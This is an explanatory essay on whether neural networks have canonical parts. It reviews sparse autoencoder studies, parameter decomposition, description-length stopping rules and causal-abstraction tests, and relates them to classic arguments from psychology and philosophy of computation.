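If a network had one correct set of smallest parts, any good method would find it, and researchers would not have to choose between a circuit of heads and a circuit of units. These parts would be the network's counterpart to Pylyshyn's functional architecture. Researchers have looked for them first in a network's activations and more recently in its weights.

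A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so units may not be the network's smallest parts. A likely reason is that networks represent many more features than they have units. Each feature is represented by a pattern of activation across many units, called a direction, and these patterns overlap. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

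A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations at one place in a network, such as the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream for one token. Call this list x. An encoder converts x into another list, f(x), which has one number for each latent in the dictionary. Nearly all of these numbers are 0. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from the few latents that are active:

f(x) = σ(W<sub>enc</sub> x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

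x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub> f(x) + b<sub>dec</sub>

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are fixed offsets, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Each latent's direction is its column in W<sub>dec</sub>. The latent's activation determines how much of that direction goes into the total.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

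The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S is a penalty for using many latents, often the sum of their activations, and λ is the penalty's weight. Suppose x is (4, 2.4), and two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have activations of 2 and 3. With no offset, the reconstruction is (3.8, 2.4), so the squared error is 0.04. If λ is 0.01, the penalty adds 0.05. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

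The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger one can cause feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives an example in which separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks may replace a general punctuation latent. In a related problem called absorption, a latent for numerical quantities stops responding to dates and percentages once those have their own latents, so its label is no longer quite accurate.

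Feature splitting is the old problem of where to stop decomposing. The smaller dictionary has a single feature for "punctuation", while the larger one has narrower features such as "comma" instead. If either feature is one of the network's parts, one of the dictionaries is missing it.

### Testing for canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a correct, or "canonical", set of units as one that is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

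A method called stitching tests for completeness by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes. The experiments used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error increases, the smaller dictionary was probably already representing the same thing, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

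There were too many combinations to try, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For GPT-2, latents tended to help if their similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and on text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by twice as much as the larger one's.

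Adding the new latents and swapping the overlapping ones turned the dictionary of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288, and both kinds of change reduced the error on average. So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and even the largest did not reconstruct the activations perfectly.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a latent for every combination, so it needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent, although the network may have no such part.

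To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It rebuilt a latent for rugby from latents for sports, words starting with R, and references to Ireland, among others.

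The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, descriptions of the pieces and asked it which of five latents they came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

These results show that many latents overlap in ways that make sense to people, but they are weaker evidence that the latents are composed of smaller parts. The pieces leave almost half the variation unexplained, and that remainder may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, another famous German physicist. A network could also store Einstein as a single item with a pattern similar to those for other scientists and other Germans, much as Chater and Oaksford's networks gave similar patterns to different fruits. The meta-SAE would then find the same pieces even though the network had not built its representation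 of Einstein from them.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They conclude that enlarging the dictionary is unlikely to produce them, and they take a pluralist approach in practice, advising researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

### A theorem about atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger dictionaries can find atomic features after all. They begin with the assumption that a network's representation of an input x is a weighted sum of directions:

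f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the network's list of numbers for x, not the autoencoder's. A is a table with M columns, each of which is one feature's direction, scaled to length 1. z(x) gives the strength of each of the M features in x, and no strength is negative. Their uniqueness theorem needs three further assumptions:

- **Sparsity.** At most K of the M features are active on any input.
- **No near-cancellation.** For some fixed γ between 0 and 1, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This guarantees that two different combinations of K features never produce the same representation.
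- **Richness.** For every set of K features, there are inputs that use only features from that set, with strengths that vary freely. (Formally, no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the combinations of strengths that occur.)

Now suppose that someone finds another dictionary that also gives f(x) exactly for every input. It has m directions, uses at most k of them at a time, and meets the corresponding condition on cancellation. The theorem states that it must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, if any of the following holds:

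- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

The last two cases are proofs that no such dictionary exists. No dictionary, however large, is enough to describe every input with fewer than K features at a time. A dictionary with even one fewer entry requires at least twice as many features for some inputs.

This is a strong result, but the colours and shapes don't meet its conditions. Some pairs of features never occur together, because no square is both entirely red and entirely blue. If each colour is either present or absent, the strengths don't vary either. This is why nine combined entries can describe every object exactly, using one entry per object. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could not represent every combination of strengths, because increasing it would increase both.

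Whether the theorem applies to a language model therefore depends largely on richness, which nested categories violate. Every text about dogs is also about animals, so the "dog" feature is never active without the "animal" feature. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 such pairs of broader and narrower latents in one of their dictionaries. They show that in these cases one can subtract some of the "animal" direction from the "dog" direction, increase the strength of "animal" to compensate, and describe every input equally well. Each feature is still active on the same inputs. So when features are nested, the theory does not give a unique set of directions.

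### From the theory to real dictionaries

Real autoencoders have too few latents for every feature and rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for this situation, the recovery principle. It applies to dictionaries that use the right number of features per input and have close to the lowest possible error. A dictionary of size m will contain a close approximation to feature i if

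p<sub>i</sub> ≥ C T(m)

where p<sub>i</sub> is how often the feature is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the combined frequency of all the features that are rarer than the m-th most common one. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

Their informal explanation is about words. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement from their window every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to mention a tree by itself, this person would need a second word to take the pavement away, when "tree" alone would do. Ordinary words therefore make better use of a limited vocabulary.

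If the frequency of features falls as the inverse square of their rank, the number of features the theorem guarantees a dictionary will recover grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers so that computers can compare texts. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

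They first predicted that many latents in small dictionaries would reappear in all the larger ones. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary.

The next prediction was that dictionaries trained on different collections of text would share the features common in both collections. Depending on the pair of collections, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, never more than 15% matched, and usually about 1% did. Similarity between the collections therefore does not fully explain the overlap. Still, a large part of a dictionary trained on one collection is likely to be missing from a dictionary trained on another.

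The most surprising prediction was that broad latents lost through splitting would return in still larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues explain this with pets. If the dictionary has room for one entry, the best choice is a blend that is active for all pets. With room for two, the best choices are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no entry is active for pets in general. With room for three, the dictionary can have "pet", "dog" and "cat" as separate entries. Peng and colleagues call the blends molecules.

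Something similar happened to a latent for words beginning with "a":

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" words detected | "ap" words detected | "as" words detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those words instead. The dictionary with 131,072 latents had both the narrow latents and a broad one.

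However, the dictionaries also differed in how many latents could be active at once. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 in the four smallest dictionaries and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. The broad latent may have returned because more latents could be active together rather than because the dictionary was larger. This supports their view that splitting is an effect of the method, but it suggests that dictionary size matters less than predicted.

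### Where the two studies conflict

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that many latents match across dictionary sizes and that small dictionaries are incomplete, as the recovery principle requires.

They disagree about whether large dictionaries contain blends. Leask and colleagues think that enlarging a dictionary produces more of them, because the sparsity penalty favours them. Peng and colleagues think that blends break up into atoms once the dictionary is large enough and enough latents can be active. But the two groups looked at different things:

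| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Two language models | Two embedding models |
| What the autoencoder rebuilds | Activations inside the network for one token | The network's final summary of a whole text |
| Latents in the dictionary | 768 to 98,304 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Latents active at once | About 35 to 44 at every size | 32, rising to 128 |

The number of active latents matters most. The average number hardly changed as the GPT-2 dictionaries became 128 times larger, and the dictionary with the Einstein latent used about 42 at a time. Peng and colleagues can argue that this was too few and that their theory predicts blends in such a dictionary.

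Their own evidence has a similar gap, because they treat the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms but did not train a meta-SAE to check whether those latents also decompose. They found that the directions for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" became almost perpendicular between 32,768 and 131,072 latents, which suggests that the directions no longer shared an "a" component. But the number of active latents doubled over the same range, so this comparison also fails to separate the effect of dictionary size from the effect of having more active latents.

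One could test this by training dictionaries on GPT-2, allowing more active latents in the larger ones, and then trying to decompose them. If "Einstein" still divided into "scientist" and "German", too strict a limit on active latents could not be the explanation. Peng and colleagues name activations inside language models as the next thing to study.

Even then, researchers have to choose how many latents can be active. The theory assumes they choose the right number, which nobody knows for a real network. If they kept raising the number until splitting stopped, the lack of splitting would hardly be evidence that they had found atoms.

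Both studies also depend on how they decide that two latents are the same. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. In their simplest model of splitting, a broad latent becomes several narrow ones with the same direction, so cosine similarity would count each narrow latent as a perfect match for the broad one. Peng and colleagues also compared when latents were active, and by that measure 60% and 66% of the latents in the 4,096 dictionaries persisted, so much of the persistence is real.

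Suvorikova and colleagues discuss a third kind of similarity, based on how removing each latent changes the network's output. This is the most relevant kind for learning what parts a network uses, but neither study matched latents this way.

A stricter search for stable latents found far fewer. Martin-Linares and Ling trained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B in seven rounds, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds. Only the most general group of latents was eligible, so 197 is not an estimate of how many parts the model has. The rounds were also not independent, because the researchers copied part of each selected latent into the next round.

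### Decomposing weights instead of activations

A network's weights determine how it computes its activations, so some researchers try to divide the weights, rather than the activations, into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed that these parts, called parameter components, should each be simple and together add up to the original weights, and that the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

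Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Many units in several layers might contribute to storing this fact, but it could still be a single component. Removing that component should change only the network's predictions about the sky. Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it found those mechanisms with only small errors. The method needed too much computation for much larger networks, because every component was as big as the whole network.

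*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the parts much smaller by dividing each table of weights into rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece measures its input along one direction and produces an output along one direction. For example, a piece might add the two numbers in its input and put double the total in the first position of its output, turning (3, 2) into (10, 0).

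There are endless ways to write a table of weights as a sum of such pieces, just as there are endless ways to write 10 as a sum. To choose among them, the method uses an auxiliary network that rates each piece's causal importance for each input from 0 to 1. Removing all or part of a piece rated 0, along with any combination of other unimportant pieces, should not change the output. Training tests this by weakening pieces at random, while a penalty keeps the ratings low.

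This makes splitting a bad strategy. Suppose the method replaced one general piece with ten specialised ones, each of which did the whole job in its own context. The output would be right with the other nine switched off. But the method also tests the network with some of those nine left on, and then several pieces do the same job at once and the output is too large. Dividing the piece into two halves that the network always needs together doesn't help either, because both halves then count as important.

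Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version to all of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Random tests can miss the most harmful combinations, so this version adds adversarial ablations, in which an optimiser searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal damages the output most. Of the 38,912 pieces available, the method used about 10,000. On average, 205 of those used mattered for any one token.

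Some of these pieces cross boundaries that circuit analysts usually take for granted, such as those between attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that implements attention to the previous token across several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. One head in the model mostly attends to the previous token, and a researcher who stopped decomposing at heads would probably attribute the function to that head.

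To test for splitting, they ran the method with room for half, one, two and four times the original number of pieces. Every run used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, counting those active at least once in a million tokens, and accuracy stayed about the same. Transcoders, the tools behind attribution graphs, used nearly all the latents they were given, whether that was about 4,000 or 32,000.

This is good evidence that the number of pieces does not depend on how much room a researcher provides. But two decompositions can have the same number of pieces without having the same pieces, and the number may still depend on other choices. In some decompositions, one rank-one piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that is larger for one frequently used piece than for two rarer ones. They had a good reason to add it, but a heavier or lighter penalty could change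 the count. The rank-one pieces are also only an intermediate result. A further procedure groups them into larger components, and one of its settings trades the number of components against their complexity.

Removing pieces classed as unimportant can still change the model's predictions. In a search for harmful removals, the predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. With only the important pieces left in, the model predicted about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training.

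Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition need only be robust to the changes people are likely to make in practice, not to every possible attack. A network's inactive circuits may each add a tiny amount of noise that normally averages out, and an attacker could remove exactly those whose noise cancels the rest. Similarly, some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit made a noticeable difference only in combination. Limiting the requirement to likely changes is sensible, but then whether a piece counts as unused depends partly on what somebody plans to do with the network.

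They also say that parts with all the right properties are strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms only if one first accepts, as a philosophical position, that networks other than toys have such mechanisms. The designers of a toy network know its mechanisms and can check the parts against them. In a language model, the only evidence that the parts are real is that they have the required properties, so finding such parts cannot show that those were the right properties to require.

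### Description length as a stopping rule

Braun and colleagues justified their three requirements by appealing to description length, the number of bits needed to state something under a given code. The idea is that the shortest complete description of the data is the best one. Researchers using this as a stopping rule would divide a part only if doing so made the whole description shorter.

Description length improves on counting active latents. Suppose there are 100 colours and 100 shapes instead of three of each. A dictionary with 200 separate entries uses two of them for every object, while one with 10,000 combined entries uses only one. By that count, the combined dictionary is twice as good. But identifying an entry takes more bits in a larger dictionary. Two entries from the 200 take 2 × log₂ 200, or about 15.3 bits, and one from the 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, so the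 combined dictionary saves only two bits per object.

The description must also include the dictionary. If each entry is a direction of 768 numbers, and each number takes 8 bits, then 200 entries take about 1.2 million bits and 10,000 take about 61 million. At a saving of two bits per object, the larger dictionary would need about 30 million objects to make up the difference. The best place to stop would therefore depend on the number of objects being described.

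It would also depend on the code. The figure of 15.3 bits assumes that either entry could be any of the 200, and that their order matters. Neither assumption is necessary:

| How the code identifies an object | Bits per object |
|---|---|
| Two of 200 entries, in a particular order | 15.3 |
| Two different entries out of 200, in any order | 14.3 |
| One of 100 colours and one of 100 shapes | 13.3 |
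| One of 10,000 combinations | 13.3 |

A code built on the assumption that every object has one colour and one shape removes the combined dictionary's advantage entirely, and no number of objects would then justify the extra entries. Another code can favour the combined dictionary. If every combined direction is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, the code can list the 200 colour and shape directions and add a rule for combining them. The description of the 10,000 entries is then hardly longer than that of the 200, and under the first code in the table the combined dictionary gives the shorter total description after very few objects.

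The best choice of parts also depends on the objects. If every colour came with only one shape, 100 combined entries would be enough, and each object would take only 6.6 bits. It makes sense to combine features that nearly always occur together, but features that occur together in one dataset may not in another.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use description length to give a general account of when to divide a part. They add up the amount of description needed for the components, the amount needed for the connections between them, and the amount of explanation a person needs to understand the components. The first two are the kind of complexity measures that Palmer and Kimchi had found missing in 1986. Dividing a part usually makes the components simpler and the connections more complicated. Gauderis and colleagues consider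 it worthwhile if the net reduction in description is at least as large as any increase in explanation.

They illustrate this with a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection. The last column below shows what happens if a component or connection costs 100 bits instead:

| Description of the classifier | Components and connections | Weights | Total bits | Total at 100 bits each |
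|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided component | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,348 |
| Divided, but the colour part also uses results from the animal part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,664 |
| Divided into separate animal and colour parts | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,500 |

Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each weight or connection matters less than which description comes out shorter. But that number can change which description is shorter. At 16 bits, dividing the classifier into separate parts gives the shortest description, while above about 75 bits, leaving it undivided does. The description with separate parts is shorter than the tangled one whatever the number of bits, because it has fewer weights and fewer connections. Description length can therefore rule out some decompositions, but it cannot always determine whether to divide a part at all.

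The effort an explanation takes is harder to measure, because it depends on what the person already knows. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the kinds of parts people find easiest to understand. If the code succeeds, shorter descriptions will also be easier to understand, because the code was chosen to make them so. The researchers say their results don't assume that such a code will find simple parts in every model.

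It is also unclear what the description should describe. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder aims for a short description of activations, while their own method aims for a short description of the weights that matter on each input. Researchers really want a short description of the computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that they lack a principled general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

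Any such measure would have to treat some operations as simple. The MLP that Yip and colleagues studied has a short description for a reader who knows what an integral is, but a much longer one for a reader who has only addition and multiplication. Choosing a code, like choosing the elementary information processes in Newell and Simon's theory, determines which operations a theorist can state in one step.

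## Whether matching an algorithm shows that a network runs it

A theorist who has chosen a set of basic operations still needs evidence that the system performs them. Usually the evidence is that an algorithm built from those operations behaves like the person or network being studied. In the 1970s, psychologists found that very different algorithms can fit the same behaviour. Neural network researchers have the same problem, even though they can read and change every part of the network.

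### Two results from psychology

In Sternberg's memory-search experiments, each extra digit on the list added about the same amount to people's response times. These times are consistent with people comparing digits one by one, but in the early 1970s the psychologist James Townsend proved that a system comparing all the digits at once can produce the same times.

Suppose a system compares digits one at a time, taking an average of 40 milliseconds per digit, or 160 for four digits. Suppose also that a comparison is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has been running. A parallel system could start all four comparisons together and divide a fixed capacity equally among them, so that each runs at a quarter of full speed. The first to finish would take 40 milliseconds on average. The other three would then share the whole capacity and speed up, so the next would finish after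 another 40 milliseconds on average, and so on, for an average total of 160. The two systems would have the same distribution of total times, as well as the same average.

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson made a similar argument about mental images. Suppose one theory is that people store a figure as a picture and rotate it, and a rival is that they store it as a list of statements. The rival theory can include a process that converts the list into a picture, rotates the picture and converts the result back into a list. If every picture corresponds to exactly one list, both theories predict the same answers. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone cannot show which kind of representation people use, because a different process can always compensate for a different representation.

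Anderson's argument is weaker than it looks, because the rival theory still requires a picture for every rotation, and the conversions should take time. Even so, the two arguments show how hard it is to establish strong equivalence from answers and reaction times.

Townsend later helped develop experiments that can distinguish the two kinds of system. The experimenter makes one item hard to see, then the other, then both. If people process the items one after the other, the two delays add up. If they process both at once and wait for the slower one, the delays overlap, so making both items hard to see slows them by less than the sum of the two separate delays. The method assumes that the experimenter can interfere with one part of the process without affecting the others.

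### Does a rock run every program?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the problem goes far beyond psychology, because every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explains Putnam's construction and replies to it.

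Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. Tiny physical changes ensure that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call its conditions during the seven minutes s1 to s7. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

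In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If this is right, asking which operations a brain performs is pointless, since any answer would be true under some mapping.

Chalmers replies that running an automaton also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. To run the automaton, the rock must be such that it would go from state A to state B however it had got into A. The same must hold for every rule of the automaton, including rules that were never used during those seven minutes. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. If a cloud had passed over, the rock might have entered a condition that the mapping doesn't include.

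Chalmers goes on to show that this reply needs strengthening. An object with a clock and a dial can meet the new demand for any automaton without inputs. The clock reliably goes through a sequence of states, the dial stays wherever somebody sets it, and each setting provides a new sequence of states to label. Adding inputs to the automaton helps, but not enough. If a device outputs 0 for every number it receives, and also has a dial and a record of its inputs, then under a suitable mapping it runs a program that checks whether each number is prime and outputs 0 either way.

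Chalmers therefore requires the automaton's states to have several components, as a computer's memory does. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must change as the automaton's rules require for every combination of their states. Some false implementations remain logically possible, but a false implementation with only three components would triple in size at every step and soon outgrow the known universe.

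Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, every open physical system reproduces the sequence of states an automaton goes through on a particular run. This claim is weaker than Putnam's. Chalmers had already distinguished such a sequence from the automaton itself. A psychologist needs to know which automaton is running, because a record of one memory search is not enough to predict what will happen with a longer list.

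Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that nothing in physics makes a state a symbol, so a system computes only relative to someone who interprets it. But people also choose the units for a mountain's height, and they can still get the height wrong. Similarly, once someone has specified an algorithm and how the system's states map onto it, it is a matter of fact whether the system would behave as the algorithm and mapping require.

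### Swapping internal states

Chalmers's demand is difficult to test in a brain, because experimenters can rarely put one component into a chosen state and leave the rest alone. In an artificial network they can. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain how, using a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Their hypothesis is that it first adds x and y and then adds z to the result. To test whether a particular group of units holds the partial sum x + y, a researcher can do the following:

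1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activations of the group.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same change to the algorithm. Its partial sum becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the original z gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer 12.

This procedure, called an interchange intervention, tests whether the network would have answered 12 if the group had held a 9.

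One swap is not enough. In this example, the network would also answer 12 if the group held y + z or x + z. A different second input separates the hypotheses:

| What the group holds | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after a swap from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| The total | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks (2025)* compares the same three partial sums, layer by layer, in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers.

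If the network and the algorithm agree after every corresponding change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is a change to the network. The function ω converts that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ converts the network's states into the algorithm's. Running the changed network and then translating its states must give the same result as running the changed algorithm. In practice, researchers report the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

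A network can fail this test. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether one contradicts the other. One network was right about 88% of the time on new pairs, and its internal states partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The other was right 46% of the time, and they found no such match in it.

Researchers often cannot find an algorithm's variables in separate groups of units, because networks spread information across many units. They therefore use an alignment map, which is a reversible way of rewriting a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. Suppose a network represents the quantities 3 and 2 by their sum and difference, so two units hold 5 and 1. To change the 3 to a 7, a researcher converts 5 and 1 back into 3 and 2, makes the change, and converts 7 and 2 into 9 and 5.

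Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning both "same" or both "different". The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of units, but they could match it after rotating the layer's activations, which means describing the same activations along different axes.

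Rotation does not meet Chalmers's requirement that each component occupy its own physical region. He warned that if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system could determine each component's value, the components would no longer be independent and the requirement would not be an effective constraint.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is a serious problem for causal abstraction. If alignment maps can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

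- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as all possible texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
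- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer almost certainly meets the second one before training, if the numbers inside the network are perfectly precise.

The three-number task shows roughly why the theorem is true. Suppose a layer only stores x, y and z, and the network later adds them in some other way. The map can calculate x + y from the stored numbers and treat the result as one of the layer's variables. After a swap, the reverse map can produce whatever activations make the network output 12. The network therefore passes the test even though the map did the first addition.

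The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see whether they could find one. They used the indirect-object task, with sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the keys. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated later in the sentence. The algorithm then answers with the other name. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training.

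With a complicated enough map, even models with random weights matched the algorithm after essentially every swap. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect matches at every stage of training. The untrained models do not meet the theorem's last condition, so the experiments found matches in cases the proof does not cover.

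This is very strong evidence that a high percentage of successful swaps does not, by itself, show that a network runs an algorithm. A model with random weights cannot identify indirect objects, so the ability must have come from the map. On the task with two pairs of objects, however, the trained maps never did better than chance for an algorithm that copies the first object and works out the rest in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps were too small.

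### Counting the rivals

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the usual tests when no complicated map is involved. They trained networks small enough for the researchers to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or, like the gate in Block's adder.

There are several ways to build exclusive-or from simpler logical operations. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

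Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that could do the task with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched either one under every swap. They found 159 in total, including matches for both algorithms.

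As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that can each do the task alone may both belong to the mechanism, like a person's two kidneys, and some circuits may contain units they don't need. The hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit are more troubling, because they attribute different operations to the same units.

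Descriptions at different levels of detail would not conflict, just as a description of a neuron does not conflict with a description of its ion channels. But a network cannot use both methods of computing exclusive-or in the same units at the same level of detail.

The tiny networks may also be unusually ambiguous, because exclusive-or has only four input combinations, which allow few tests. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as functions were added, but only up to four functions. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

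Méloux and colleagues question whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions, and an engineer may care only that an explanation helps control the network. But uniqueness matters to someone who wants to identify a network's basic operations, because rival explanations list different ones.

### Which maps to allow

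The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, in which every new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. The reason is that units take weighted sums too, so the next layer can easily use information in this form. In the Pythia experiments, the success of linear maps also rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively reassuring but could not justify it formally.

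Linear maps can miss variables that a network stores, since some small networks store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear map can separate. They can also find intermediate steps that the network doesn't perform. For example, a network might store x, y and z in three units and add all three in a single step. Rotating the axes for x and y by 45 degrees gives one new axis for their sum and one for their difference. If we run the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replace only the sum with its value from 4, 6 and 9, the sum becomes 10 and the difference stays at 1. The units then hold 4.5, 5.5 and 3, and the network outputs 13. An algorithm that adds x and y first would also give 13 after this swap. The same method works for y + z and x + z, so the network passes the test for three different orders of addition even though it adds all three numbers at once.

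*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem. In its hypothetical example, a unit added to a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. A direction elsewhere in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the unit and the direction into a single variable. Swapping that variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then also moves the activations along the direction for number, and can change "is" to "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb.

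In this example, the model's ordinary behaviour would expose the mistake, because the model writes "is" after "the woman". A false variable would be harder to catch if its algorithm also fitted the ordinary answers. With linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, the researchers found such "parasite features" in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

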